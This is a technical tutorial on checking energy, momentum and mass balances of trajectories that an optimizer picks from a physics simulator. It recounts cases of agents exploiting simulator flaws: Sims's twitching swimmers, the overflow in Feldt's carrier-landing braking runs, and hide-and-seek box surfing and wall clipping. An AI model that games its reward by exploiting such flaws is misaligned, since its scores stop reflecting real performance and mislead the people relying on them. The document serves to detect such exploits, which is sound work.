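# Checking energy, momentum and mass balance on trajectories chosen by an optimizer

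## Why optimized trajectories break physical laws

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move under the forces acting on them. Engineers use simulators to design controllers for robots, vehicles and chemical plants because a computer can try thousands of motions in the time a real machine takes to try one, and a failed attempt breaks nothing. Usually a second program, called an optimizer, scores each simulated motion and searches for motions that score higher. Simulators contain errors, however, and some motions score high because of them. A simulated robot may run fast because its legs push well against the ground, or because a flaw in the arithmetic adds a little energy at every stride. One way to catch such a flaw is to check the balance of energy, momentum and mass. An engineer adds up what entered and left the system during the recorded motion and looks for a surplus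 with no recorded source.

### Simulators, optimizers and balances

A simulator advances time in small steps of h seconds. For a mechanical system, the state at time t is the positions and velocities of all the parts. Each step computes the forces on those parts, then the resulting accelerations, and uses these to produce the state at time t + h. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a simulator common in robotics research, describes this sequence. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes a close variant for another engine, which updates the velocities, corrects them for contacts and other constraints, and then updates the positions. Real forces change continuously during a step, but the simplest simulators compute them once per step and treat them as constant, so every step introduces a small error. These errors can cancel over time or accumulate.

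A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and forces in one simulated run. An optimizer is any procedure that picks trajectories, or the controllers that produce them, by their score. A planner searches directly for a good sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error against a numerical reward to train a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. Evolutionary search keeps the best candidates from a population, copies them with random changes and tests the copies.

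The simulator is the optimizer's only source of physical laws. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, points out that human players respect many unwritten limits out of common sense and physical intuition, while only programmed limits constrain a trained agent. An exploit is behaviour whose high score depends on an error or omission in the simulator.

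Conservation laws are the simplest relations that every real motion must satisfy. A conserved quantity is a number that can be computed from the state and stays constant throughout the motion. *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, a textbook chapter on numerical integration, uses the pendulum as an example. With mass, rod length and gravity all set to 1, its energy is ½p² − cos q, where q is the angle from the vertical and p is the angular velocity. As the pendulum swings down, the first term increases and the second decreases by the same amount.

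Total energy, momentum and mass stay constant only in a closed system. A robot is not closed, because its motors add energy and friction removes it. In an open system, the change in a quantity equals what entered minus what left. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this balance to simulated systems with motors, where the change in total energy has to equal the work the motors did. It defines the energy error as the difference between the two. Only outside forces change total momentum, so a walking robot can gain forward momentum from the ground but not from its own knees. For a liquid in a tank, the change in mass equals inflow minus outflow.

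The residual is the part of the change that the balance does not account for. Suppose a simulated robot gains 12 joules of energy while its motors do 9 joules of work and friction removes 1. The balance accounts for 8 joules of the gain, so the residual is 4 joules. The positive sign means that the robot gained energy with no physical source.

### The swimmers that twitched

In the best-known case, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks producing the torques at their joints. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes how he tested several hundred creatures on a task such as swimming, kept the most successful, then copied, combined and randomly mutated their genes to fill the next generation.

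*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Sims's swimming experiments, and the account is close to first-hand because Sims is a co-author. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method to advance the state, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors at faster motion. Evolution produced creatures that quickly twitched small body parts, gained "free energy" from the errors and swam at unrealistic speeds. The jumping experiments revealed a separate bug in how the simulator handled collisions. After Sims patched the simulator, evolution found ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

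The anecdote gives no numbers, but the mechanism is simple enough to work out for a mass on a spring, the smallest system that can oscillate.

### How Euler's method creates energy

Let x be the position of the mass, v its velocity and ω its natural frequency in radians per second. A stiff spring or a light mass gives a high ω. The explicit Euler method computes the new position and the new velocity from the old values of both:

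x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½v² + ½ω²x², and in reality it never changes. Putting the new values into the formula gives

E_new = ½(v − hω²x)² + ½ω²(x + hv)²

Multiplying out the squares produces two cross terms, −hω²xv and +hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is

E_new = (1 + h²ω²)·E

*Symplectic integration methods* (Roussel, 2019) derives the same factor line by line, writing ω² as the spring stiffness divided by the mass. The factor doesn't depend on the mass's position or direction of motion, so every step adds energy, and the additions compound. The table uses a time step of 0.01 seconds.

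| Frequency ω | Energy factor per step | After 10 steps (0.1 s) | After 100 steps (1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 1.0001 | 1.001 | 1.01 |
| 10 rad/s | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 50 rad/s | 1.25 | 9.3 | about 5 billion |

The last entry is absurd, and a full simulator would hit a joint limit or crash long before reaching it. But five times the frequency gives 25 times the gain per step, so faster twitching is rewarded more. The formula also suggests that the creatures twitched *small* parts because a lighter part has a higher ω for a given stiffness.

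On a suitably scaled plot of position against velocity, the true motion follows a circle whose radius represents the energy. An Euler step follows the tangent, so it always ends outside the circle, at a higher energy. The textbook chapter shows the resulting outward spiral for a pendulum and for a planet's orbit. In the orbit, angular momentum also drifts, with an error that grows in proportion to time.

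Even tiny factors matter if the run is long. In *The Failure of Naive Integration*, an astrobytes-edu course page for astronomers, a factor of only 1.0004 per step makes the simulated planet spiral away from its star over many orbits.

Sims's creatures swam in water, and drag removes energy. If a drag force slows the mass at a rate γ times its velocity, the energy is multiplied at each step by about 1 + h²ω² − hγ, averaged over a cycle. The numerical gain exceeds the drag loss whenever ω² is greater than γ/h, which means above 10 rad/s when γ = 1 per second and h = 0.01 seconds. A slow stroke at 5 rad/s correctly loses energy. It has 47 percent left after one second when it should have 37 percent, but few people would notice the difference on a screen. A twitch at 20 rad/s ends the same second with about 19 times the energy it started with. This fits the report that the method worked well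 for typical motion, and tests with ordinary strokes would have given little reason to distrust the simulator.

The usual fix is semi-implicit Euler, which updates one of the two variables first and uses its new value to update the other. Roussel shows that this method exactly conserves an energy that differs from the true one by a term proportional to the time step h, so the true energy oscillates instead of growing. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler, on the grounds that the semi-implicit version is "strictly better", and DART uses the semi-implicit version by default.

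Sims's particular bug is therefore rare in current engines, but other spurious energy gains are not. Semi-implicit Euler also becomes unstable when the time step h exceeds about 2/ω, which for a step of 0.01 seconds means vibrations above about 200 rad/s. MuJoCo's manual warns that fast-spinning free bodies with uneven mass distribution can gain energy and diverge if the integrator treats gyroscopic forces explicitly. It also provides a pendulum mechanism that diverges quickly under two of the available integrators, one of them the recommended default for most models. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) adds an energy-violation term to training to keep policies from exploiting integration errors.

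A simulated body can also gain momentum without pushing on anything. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The environment let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground, so the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, where a real body would have nothing to push against.

### Why the search ends up at the error

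An error can be very rare and still decide the outcome. Imagine an optimizer that tries 10,000 random motions, of which one in a thousand sets off an error that multiplies the score. Ten runs contain the error. If the optimizer keeps the ten best, it may well keep exactly those ten, and a flaw that touched 0.1 percent of the runs now touches all the survivors. Evolutionary search then breeds from them. A planner that follows gradients does not even need the lucky accident, since a slight increase in twitching brings a slight increase in score and the search climbs from there. (The statistics of this effect matter for setting a tolerance, which a later section takes up.)

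Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 case in which the software engineer Robert Feldt evolved control programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They commanded forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory format, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the plane or the pilot, so the program received a perfect score. Sensible braking programs never come near such forces, so even a thousand tests with them would not have revealed the fault.

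A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the trajectory an optimizer picks, because the average is taken over ordinary motions and the optimizer's trajectory is not one of them. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) calls this problem model exploitation and describes it as optimization finding the parts of the state space where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

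Much of the measured evidence comes from learned world models, which are neural networks trained to predict what happens next and used in place of a hand-written simulator. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) calls planning an adversarial attack on the planner's own model, and demonstrates this on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The model had learned from recordings of a conventional controller. The optimized plan moved the valves abruptly, in a way the model could not predict accurately, and the reactor's pressure exceeded its 300 kPa limit.

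*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a model can fit validation data better and still be worse for planning. A planner using a learned model of a cart balancing a pole earned a reward of 176. A search for model parameters that would make the planner fail then found a version that cut the reward to 98, while the fit to validation data slightly improved. Because the search was designed to find such a model, the result doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found a similar gap without such a search. Mean squared error could not be used to tell which of two trained models would plan better. In one task, catching a ball in a cup, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup.

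A general theorem underlies these cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B in the model but lower in reality. It proves that when policies can vary continuously, a model is exploitable unless it puts all of them in exactly the right order, or they all score the same in the model or in reality. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and the difference in score between A and B may be too small to matter.

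The paper bounds the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probabilities it assigns to the next state. A simple form of the bound allows a reversal of up to about 100δ when planning over about 10 steps, and 10,000δ over about 100 steps. If δ is 0.001, that is 1 percent of the maximum possible score over 10 steps and 10 percent over 100. The actual reversal may be much smaller. But because δ is the largest error, it can be large even when the model's average error is small.

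Planners do not always exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns for a planner that had to swing up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It suggests that the differences were small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This fits the bound, but one task is weak evidence. An optimized trajectory is therefore suspect and still has to be checked.

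### What a check can offer

There is usually no known correct trajectory to compare an optimized one with. The motion is new and often strange, and a trial on real hardware may be expensive or dangerous.

An energy balance can reveal an error even when the correct trajectory is unknown. Suppose an undriven, frictionless spring oscillates at 10 rad/s and starts with 1 joule of energy. After a hundred steps of explicit Euler, the recorded energy is 2.7 joules. No outside force did work on the system, so the extra 1.7 joules must be an error in either the simulator or the recording. The same check works for a swimmer with twenty joints, even though no formula gives its correct path. The work done at the joints, minus the energy lost to drag, should equal the swimmer's change in energy.

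*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the engineer does not start with the energy formula, by recovering the formula from recorded motion. Some exploits leave every balance intact, particularly those that rely on physics the simulator omits. But when an exploit does depend on a broken balance, the optimizer has already searched thousands of runs for the places where the error raises the score most, so one audit of the winning trajectory can expose a fault that many ordinary test runs would miss.

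## Writing the balances and computing them from a recorded run

To audit a recorded trajectory, the engineer first sets a boundary by deciding which bodies belong to the system. The engineer then writes a formula for the energy, momentum or mass those bodies hold and lists everything that can carry that quantity across the boundary. For a walking robot, the boundary usually encloses the robot but not the floor, so the floor's push counts as an outside force. If the boundary also encloses the floor, the push is internal and cancels out of the momentum balance. Either boundary works as long as the whole calculation uses the same one.

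### Energy

Robot simulators usually describe a posture by a list of numbers q, one for each independent way the machine can move, such as a joint angle or the height of the trunk. The list q̇ holds their rates of change. The energy of the whole machine is

E = ½ q̇ᵀ M(q) q̇ + V(q)

The first term is kinetic energy. M(q) is the mass matrix, a table of how strongly the machine's inertia resists each motion, and the superscript ᵀ turns the column of velocities into a row so that the product is a single number. V(q) is the potential energy from height and stretched springs.

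In the pendulum formula given earlier, M is 1 and V is −cos q. In larger machines, the mass matrix M changes with posture. A 2 kg weight in a hand 0.8 m from the shoulder has a rotational inertia of 1.28 kg·m² about the shoulder. Bending the elbow to bring the hand to 0.4 m reduces this to 0.32 kg·m². At 2 radians per second, the weight has a kinetic energy of 2.56 J at 0.8 m and 0.64 J at 0.4 m, so an audit that reuses the mass matrix from an earlier posture will show false energy gains and losses as the arm folds.

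Adding up the energy of the parts should give the same total. Each part contributes ½mv² for the motion of its centre of mass, ½ωᵀIω for its rotation at angular velocity ω with inertia I, and mgz for its height z. Any springs add their stored energy. This method takes more code but does not use the simulator's mass matrix, so a disagreement between the two totals exposes an error in the matrix or in the readings.

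Between two instants of the run, the balance is

E_end − E_start = W_act + W_ext − D + r

W_act is the work done by the actuators. W_ext is the work done by outside forces other than gravity, which V already covers. D is the energy lost to friction, damping and impacts, and r is the residual. With motor torques u, each step of h seconds adds uᵀq̇·h to W_act. An outside force F on a point moving at velocity v adds F·v·h to W_ext, so the floor does no work on a stationary foot. Joint damping adds q̇ᵀCq̇·h to D, where C holds the damping coefficients.

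Velocity changes during a step, so using its value at the start to compute work gives a false residual. Suppose a 10 N force pushes a 1 kg block from rest for one second, in steps of 0.01 seconds. The block ends at 10 m/s with 50 J of kinetic energy. Multiplying the force by the velocity at the start of each step gives only 49.5 J of work, so the balance shows a false gain of 0.5 J. Averaging the power at the two ends of each step gives exactly 50 J. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* uses the average because its error per step shrinks with h³, where h is the step length, compared with h² for the value at the start.

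In practice, the energy balance has more terms than motor work and friction. *Statement of energy balance*, a manual page for an engineering simulation program, lists the work done by contact penalties and constraint penalties, which are artificial forces that push overlapping bodies apart or pull separated joints back together. It also includes a term for mass that the program adds to the model. The sum of all the terms should stay constant, and the manual gives a typical error of less than 1 percent.

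*Task-space model-based control of pneumatic soft actuators* (2026) treats another artificial force the same way. Its program uses virtual forces to nudge a simulated rod toward sensor readings, and the energy analysis counts their work as supplied energy. The paper proves that the rod's equations cannot generate energy of their own, but the proof does not cover the numerical implementation or the correction terms that keep the rod's constraints satisfied. Spurious energy often enters through these, so an audit of the recorded run is still useful.

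### A hopper that jumps too high

In an invented example, a 10 kg one-legged hopper starts at rest in a crouch. An optimizer has found a jump that brings it to rest for an instant with its centre of mass 0.60 m higher. The log records 62 J of actuator work and 9 J lost to friction and damping in the joints.

Nothing moves at either end, so kinetic energy drops out. The hopper has no springs, and its stored energy has therefore risen by

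10 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.60 m = 58.9 J

The recorded work minus the recorded losses comes to 53 J, which leaves a residual of +5.9 J. A real hopper with the same work and losses would have risen 0.54 m, so the last 6 cm came from an error. Whether 5.9 J is too much depends on how large this simulator's residuals are on ordinary jumps.

The calculation relies on the hopper being at rest. If its leg were still swinging at the top of the jump, the leg's kinetic energy would have to be included in the total, and the residual would be larger.

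### Momentum

Linear momentum is the sum of mass times velocity over all the parts:

p = Σ mᵢvᵢ

p_end − p_start = Σ F_ext·h

F_ext is the total outside force at each step, this time including gravity. Momentum has a direction, so this is three balances, one for each axis. Motor torques do not appear, because the forces between two links cancel in the sum.

Suppose the hopper takes 0.46 seconds to rise from the crouch to the top. It starts and ends at rest, so its vertical momentum has no net change. Gravity pulls down with 98.1 N throughout, an impulse of 45.1 N·s, so the floor must supply an equal upward impulse. If the vertical impulses in the contact log add up to 45.1 N·s, the vertical momentum balance closes, even though the energy balance is off by 5.9 J.

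The energy and momentum balances respond to different faults. A joint error that pushes two links apart with equal and opposite forces can create energy without changing total momentum. A phantom force on the trunk changes the momentum, and it also creates energy if it pushes in the direction the trunk is moving and its work isn't logged.

Angular momentum measures rotation about a chosen point:

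L = Σ (xᵢ × mᵢvᵢ + Iᵢωᵢ)

L_end − L_start = Σ (x_F × F + τ)·h

Here xᵢ is the position of part i relative to the chosen point, × is the vector cross product, x_F is the position where an outside force F acts, and τ is any outside torque. The second sum runs over all outside forces and torques as well as over time. The formula holds for a point fixed in space, and for the centre of mass if the velocities are measured relative to it. Any other moving point adds extra terms.

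During a jump, it is convenient to compute angular momentum about the centre of mass, because gravity has no torque about that point. If drag is negligible, a robot's angular momentum stays constant until it lands. Suppose a robot turns at 3 rad/s with an inertia of 4 kg·m², then tucks in its legs and halves the inertia. Its angular momentum stays at 12 kg·m²/s, so it speeds up to 6 rad/s. Its rotational energy doubles from 18 to 36 J, and the motors supply the extra 18 J as they pull the legs in. A simulated tuck that conserves angular momentum but includes no motor work therefore fails the energy balance.

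In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) ran conservation tests on three simulators before using them to train neural networks. The tests exposed two integrator defects and a static self-force, a force that something in the simulation exerted on itself. The paper notes that these faults would otherwise have looked like instability in the trained networks.

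### Mass, and a tank that makes water

For material in a vessel, the balance is

m_end − m_start = inflow − outflow

with both flows added up over every step. If the density is constant, volumes serve as well as masses. Chemical reactions turn one substance into another, so in a reactor the balance applies to total mass or to each kind of atom. When hydrogen and oxygen form water in a sealed vessel, twice the number of hydrogen molecules plus twice the number of water molecules stays the same, because each of them contains two hydrogen atoms.

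In an invented tank model, a harmless-looking line of code breaks the mass balance. A pump moves water from tank A to tank B, and the simulator updates A by adding the inflow and subtracting what the pump removes. A large pump command can make the result negative, so the programmer has added a line that replaces negative volumes with zero.

Tank A starts a cycle empty, and a supply pipe adds 0.03 m³. The optimizer then commands the pump to move 0.05 m³ in one step. The subtraction leaves −0.02 m³ in tank A, which the guard resets to zero, while tank B receives the full 0.05 m³. Tank A's volume is unchanged over the cycle, but its net outflow is 0.02 m³, so the residual is +0.02 m³. An optimizer that earns reward for delivered water will learn to run the pump on a nearly empty tank, and fifty such cycles will create 1 m³ (about a tonne) of water.

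Checking only tank A's level would not reveal this error, because zero is a plausible level for a tank that a pump has just emptied. The audit must include the flow that reached tank B. Limiting the pump to the water available fixes the error, so that tank A loses 0.03 m³ and tank B gains the same amount.

### Joints, walls and friction

Other invariants concern positions and forces directly and need no running total. A rigid link of length ℓ between the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) satisfies

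(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² − ℓ² = 0

at every instant. If a log stores a joint angle as a cosine and a sine, their squares must add up to 1. The position of a robot's hand must agree with the position calculated from its joint angles, a calculation known as forward kinematics. Velocities must agree with the change in position from one step to the next, so a body that jumps sideways while its velocity reads zero fails at once. All these relations hold whatever the motors do, which makes them the easiest ones to test.

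Contact adds inequalities. Let φ be the gap between two solid bodies, N the force pressing them together and T the friction force along the surface. Then

φ ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, N·φ = 0, |T| ≤ μN

The bodies may not overlap. Dry contact can push but not pull, and it cannot exert a force across an open gap. Friction cannot exceed the pressing force times the friction coefficient μ.

The friction limit gives a quick test for running robots. If a robot on level ground starts and ends with no vertical velocity, the upward impulse from the floor equals the robot's weight times the elapsed time. The horizontal impulse can be at most μ times that, so the robot's speed can rise by at most μg per second, regardless of its mass or the strength of its motors. With μ = 0.8, a robot starting from rest can reach at most 7.8 m/s after one second.

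Overlap has occurred in published experiments. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of its hide-and-seek experiment, in which the hiding team learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the other team could no longer use it. The energy and momentum balances can still hold in such a case if the log contains the contact forces, but the gap φ becomes negative as soon as the ramp enters the wall.

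The gap test can miss collisions that happen between recorded positions. At 20 m/s a ball travels 0.2 m in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it can pass through a wall 0.1 m thick without ever overlapping it in the log. For fast bodies, the check has to cover the path between recorded positions as well as the positions themselves.

A balance can be written as an equation only when the log is complete or the geometry determines the answer. The table shows what can still be written in other cases.

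| Relation | Holds as an equality when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | the log has all work and all losses | energy gained ≤ work supplied |
| Linear and angular momentum | the log has all outside forces, torques and their positions | change ≤ largest impulse that the missing forces could deliver |
| Mass | the log has all flows | with an unmeasured leak, mass gained ≤ inflow − recorded outflow |
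| Link lengths, forward kinematics | the model treats the parts as rigid | in a flexible model, stretch ≤ a stated limit |
| Gap between bodies | they touch (φ = 0) | φ ≥ 0; with springy contacts, overlap ≤ a stated depth |
| Pressing force | they are apart (N = 0) | N ≥ 0 |
| Friction | they slide (T = μN, against the sliding) | while they stick, T ≤ μN |

### When the log lacks the losses

Dissipation is the entry most likely to be missing, because contact solvers often remove energy at an impact without reporting how much. Losses can only take energy away, however, so the stored energy may not rise by more than the work supplied:

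E_end − E_start ≤ W_act + W_ext

Engineers call a system passive if nobody can take more energy out of it than they put in, plus what it held at the start. Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, turned this property into a running check. A haptic interface is a motor-driven handle that pushes back on the user's hand to imitate the touch of a virtual object. Their passivity observer adds up the energy that has flowed into the object after n samples:

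E_obs(n) = h · Σ f(k)·v(k), for k = 1 to n

Here f is the force at the handle and v is the handle's velocity, with signs chosen so that their product is positive when power flows into the object. When the object starts with no stored energy, the sum falls below zero only if the object creates energy. The observer computes the sum from f and v without a model of the object, so it also works for a simulator whose code an engineer cannot inspect.

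Such energy arises, for example, when a hand presses 1 mm into a springy virtual wall and comes out again at a steady 0.2 m/s. The simulator computes the wall's force once per millisecond and holds it constant while the hand moves another 0.2 mm. The force therefore lags behind the hand's position, so it is too weak on the way in and too strong on the way out. With a stiffness of 90,000 N/m, the hand puts in 36 millijoules and gets back 54, and the observer ends at −18 millijoules. In general, the wall creates k·v·h·d joules, where k is its stiffness, v the speed of the hand, h the time step and d the depth.

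In *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002) ran an experiment with the same stiffness, sampling rate and approach speed, and the handle began to bounce against a virtual block. The observer's output stayed positive for the first two bounces, then fell further with each contact.

Their experiments also revealed a weakness in the running sum. Energy that the object absorbs early in the run offsets energy it creates later, so the created energy stays hidden until it exceeds the amount absorbed. The team therefore reset the sum to zero whenever the force had stayed below 0.2 N for 0.01 seconds, a sign that the handle was moving freely. The observer also controlled a corrective damper. With the reset, the damper activated about 200 milliseconds earlier, and the handle settled after about 8 bounces instead of 13. *Characterization of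 Real-time Haptic Feedback from Multimodal Neural Network-based Force Estimates* (2021) sums only the latest ten samples for the same purpose.

The invented hopper has the same problem. Without the 9 J of losses, the engineer can test only whether the 58.9 J of stored energy exceeds the 62 J of work. It does not, so the hopper passes by 3.1 J. An inequality reveals created energy only when the amount created exceeds the losses missing from the log, so those losses are worth recording.

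Short windows also help with recorded runs, because an engineer can apply the inequality to every tenth of a second as well as to the whole jump. The balance for each window must then include the change in stored energy. If a spring compressed before the window releases energy during it, a check that counts only force times velocity would wrongly report that energy was created.

A misplaced boundary also causes false alarms. Ryu and Kim (2005), in *Time Domain Passivity Approach for Soft and Deformable Environments*, studied an operator's arm that steers a remote arm. Their observer covered the controller but left out the remote arm, so its energy sum fell steadily while the remote arm moved through empty space, even though the motion was stable. The controller was supplying energy to drive the remote arm, whose friction and damping used it up. The team then measured the force between the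 remote arm and its surroundings, which let them include the arm's losses and made the needless corrections much smaller.

Engineers have used the observer to check simulators as well as haptic devices. *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator* (2013) describes a test rig in which robots move real hardware along computed spacecraft docking paths. The robots lagged behind their commands, and in one test the contact added about 6 millijoules of energy. The paper also reports a rebound at 26.5 mm/s after an approach at 21 mm/s, which is impossible for a passive contact. *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing of a Hybrid Docking Simulator* (2014) proposes monitoring the same sum in real time, because a rig that creates energy is not physically realistic. Both papers count created energy as positive, the opposite of Hannaford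 and Ryu's convention, so anyone who reuses the formulas should first test them on a case with a known answer.

### A balance can close on an impossible motion

So far the masses and forces in the balances have come from the simulator. This is a self-audit, which tests whether the run satisfies the simulator's own equations. A specification audit uses masses, force limits and laws that the engineer knows independently, and tests whether the motion could happen in the world the simulator is supposed to represent.

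Checking a simulator's energy balance from its own output is easy to start because many simulators already report energies. MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, for example, lists elements named e_potential and e_kinetic. But the reported values depend on conventions chosen by the simulator's developers. *Energy calculations*, a chapter in the manual for Algoryx's physics engine, notes that the engine's energy manager treats all external forces as dissipative. A thruster that speeds up a spacecraft is an external force that adds energy, so an engineer who copied the dissipation figure without reading the note would count the thruster's work as dissipation.

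Box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how much the results of the two audits can differ. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hiders learned to lock the movable ramps at the edge of the play area, far from their shelter. After 380 million games in total, the seekers responded by learning to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

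An agent in this environment is a sphere that moves by applying a horizontal force to itself, on or off the ground. It can also grab a nearby object, which binds the two. When an agent on top of a box grabs the box and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it.

As an invented example, suppose the agent and the box have a combined mass of 20 kg, the push is 100 N for half a second, and there is no friction under the box. The pair gains 50 N·s of momentum and reaches 2.5 m/s. If the log lists the push as an external force, its impulse is 100 × 0.5 = 50 N·s, so the momentum residual is zero. The energy residual is also zero, because the pair travels 0.625 m during the push and the force does 62.5 J of work, which equals the kinetic energy of 20 kg at 2.5 m/s. The simulator has applied its force correctly, so a self-audit shows no error.

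In reality, every force on one body is matched by an equal and opposite force on another. A specification audit can enforce this by requiring the log to include, for each force, the body that receives the reaction. A rider who moves forward by pushing against a box pushes the box backward. Both belong to the system, so the two forces cancel. The ledger now contains no external impulse, and the momentum residual is +50 N·s.

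Applied literally, the rule would reject every run in this environment, because agents also cross the open floor by pushing on nothing. A workable version treats the self-applied force as a push from feet or wheels, assigns the reaction to whatever the agent stands on, and limits the force to μN. Ordinary movement then passes the check because the ground takes the reaction, while surfing on a box fails because the box takes it. An agent in mid-air can't push at all, since the normal force N is zero. The list of permitted partners also needs the Earth, which takes the reaction to gravity, and the surrounding fluid, which takes the reaction to drag.

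Baker and colleagues classify surfing as an inaccuracy in the environment's design. The results of the two audits fit this classification, because the fault was in what the environment allowed an agent to do, and no improvement in the numerical method would have removed it.

A specification audit should also check hardware limits. If the hopper's push lasts 0.19 seconds, 62 J of actuator work means an average power of 326 W. A motor limited to 200 W could not deliver that, even if every balance closed. A self-audit uses the same masses as the simulator, so it cannot detect an error in them.

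### What to record

An engineer should add up work, losses and flows inside the loop that advances the physics, because the logs that come with most training software typically contain one entry per action, while the simulator takes several physics steps for each action. Suppose a motor applies 5 N·m for 0.02 seconds while its joint speeds up steadily from 0 to 4 rad/s, doing 0.2 J of work. With one log entry per action, the engineer would calculate zero work from the velocity at the start and 0.4 J from the velocity at the end. Averaging the two gives the right answer here, but only because the joint sped up evenly. A joint that moves forward and back between two entries may appear not to have moved.

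Impacts need their own entries in the energy balance because a collision can change a velocity abruptly within one step. The work done by an impact is its impulse (the force multiplied by the time it acts) times the average of the velocities before and after. A 1 kg foot that hits the floor at 4 m/s and stops receives an impulse of 4 N·s upward while its average velocity is 2 m/s downward, so it loses 8 J, all of its kinetic energy. If the work is logged as the contact force times the velocity after the step, the result is zero, because the foot has stopped by then. The balance then has a residual of −8 J even though there is no real fault. This error could also hide a real surplus of the same size elsewhere in the run by canceling it, which is worse than a false alarm.

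Code outside the simulator may also overwrite the state, for example by resetting a fallen robot, clipping a joint angle to its permitted range, or lifting a foot that has sunk into the floor. The guard in the tank model is another such edit. Edits like lifting the foot change the stored energy without any force. Raising the 10 kg hopper by 1 cm adds 0.98 J, so six such corrections during one jump would be enough to explain its 5.9 J residual. The log should record the state before and after each edit, so that the change appears as a separate entry in the ledger.

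Finally, all the quantities in a formula must describe the same instant. A simulator computes some values at the start of a step and others at the end, so a program that reads both after the step gets values from two different times. A 10 kg body rising at 3 m/s climbs 6 mm in a step of 0.002 seconds, so combining its new speed with its old height gives an energy that is wrong by 0.59 J.

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* found a small case of this in Reacher, a widely used benchmark in which a simulated arm moves its fingertip to a target. Reacher gives the learning program the cosines and sines of the joint angles and the position of the fingertip relative to the target. After each step, it takes the angles from the updated state but the fingertip position from an array that MuJoCo last filled partway through the step, so the two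 parts of the observation describe slightly different moments.

The discrepancy is too small to affect training results, but it limits exact checks on these observations to a precision of about 10⁻⁸, because forward kinematics matches the logged fingertip position no more closely than that. The paper confirmed the cause by adding one call to mj_forward, the MuJoCo function that recomputes all derived quantities from the current state. The mismatch fell from 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is ordinary rounding error.

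Keeping a separate residual for each relation in the audit exposed the fault. In the same observation, the sums of squared cosines and sines were accurate to rounding error, while the errors in the fingertip relations were about a billion times larger. A single combined error score would have looked unremarkable.

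## Deciding how large a residual is too large

The energy balance of the invented hopper left 5.9 J unexplained. Whether that points to an exploit depends on how much energy the same simulator creates or loses on ordinary jumps. A threshold of zero would fail every run, because computers round each result to about sixteen digits, integrators approximate forces that change during a step, and contact solvers stop once their answer is close enough. The audit also adds a little error when it estimates the work done within each step. The drift floor is the size of the residual that these errors leave when there is no exploit.

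### Measuring the drift floor

The simplest way to measure the floor is to simulate a system whose energy and momentum cannot change. The engineer removes the motors, damping, friction and contacts from the model, sets it moving and tracks its total energy and momentum. Any change is numerical error. Erez, Tassa and Todorov's *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015) compares MuJoCo, which they develop, with four other engines. One test used a chain of five bodies joined by frictionless hinges. The chain's kinetic energy and angular momentum should stay constant.

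A closed system leaves out contacts, which are often a large source of error. Erez and colleagues compared each engine with itself on a robot hand gripping an object and a humanoid falling to the floor. They ran the simulation with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond, then restarted it from points along that run with steps of up to 32 milliseconds and measured how far the bodies strayed from the original path. They kept the restarted runs short because small differences can grow quickly in such systems, so longer runs may disagree even though both are physically correct. An engineer can compute the energy residual on the same short runs and see how it grows with the step size.

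The residual on ordinary runs may not average zero. Erez and colleagues point out that game engines often add artificial damping to stay stable. If an engine loses 4 J on every ordinary jump, an exploit that creates 4 J brings the residual to zero, and a check that flags only positive residuals will miss it. The audit should therefore subtract the average residual of ordinary runs before checking for a surplus.

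For a complete robot with motors and contacts, the reference trajectories are ordinary runs of the same simulator that nobody selected for a high score. They need the same model, time step and solver settings as the run under audit. The robot should also move about as fast and hit the ground about as hard as it does in that run. Numerical error usually grows with speed, so a residual floor measured on gentle hops would be too low for a violent jump.

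Hand-written controllers are a safer source of fast runs than the optimizer's discarded candidates. Late in a search, many of those candidates may already use the exploit, and including them would raise the floor until the exploit looked normal. With hand-written controllers, the engineer can raise the gains until the runs cover the speeds and impact forces of the winning run.

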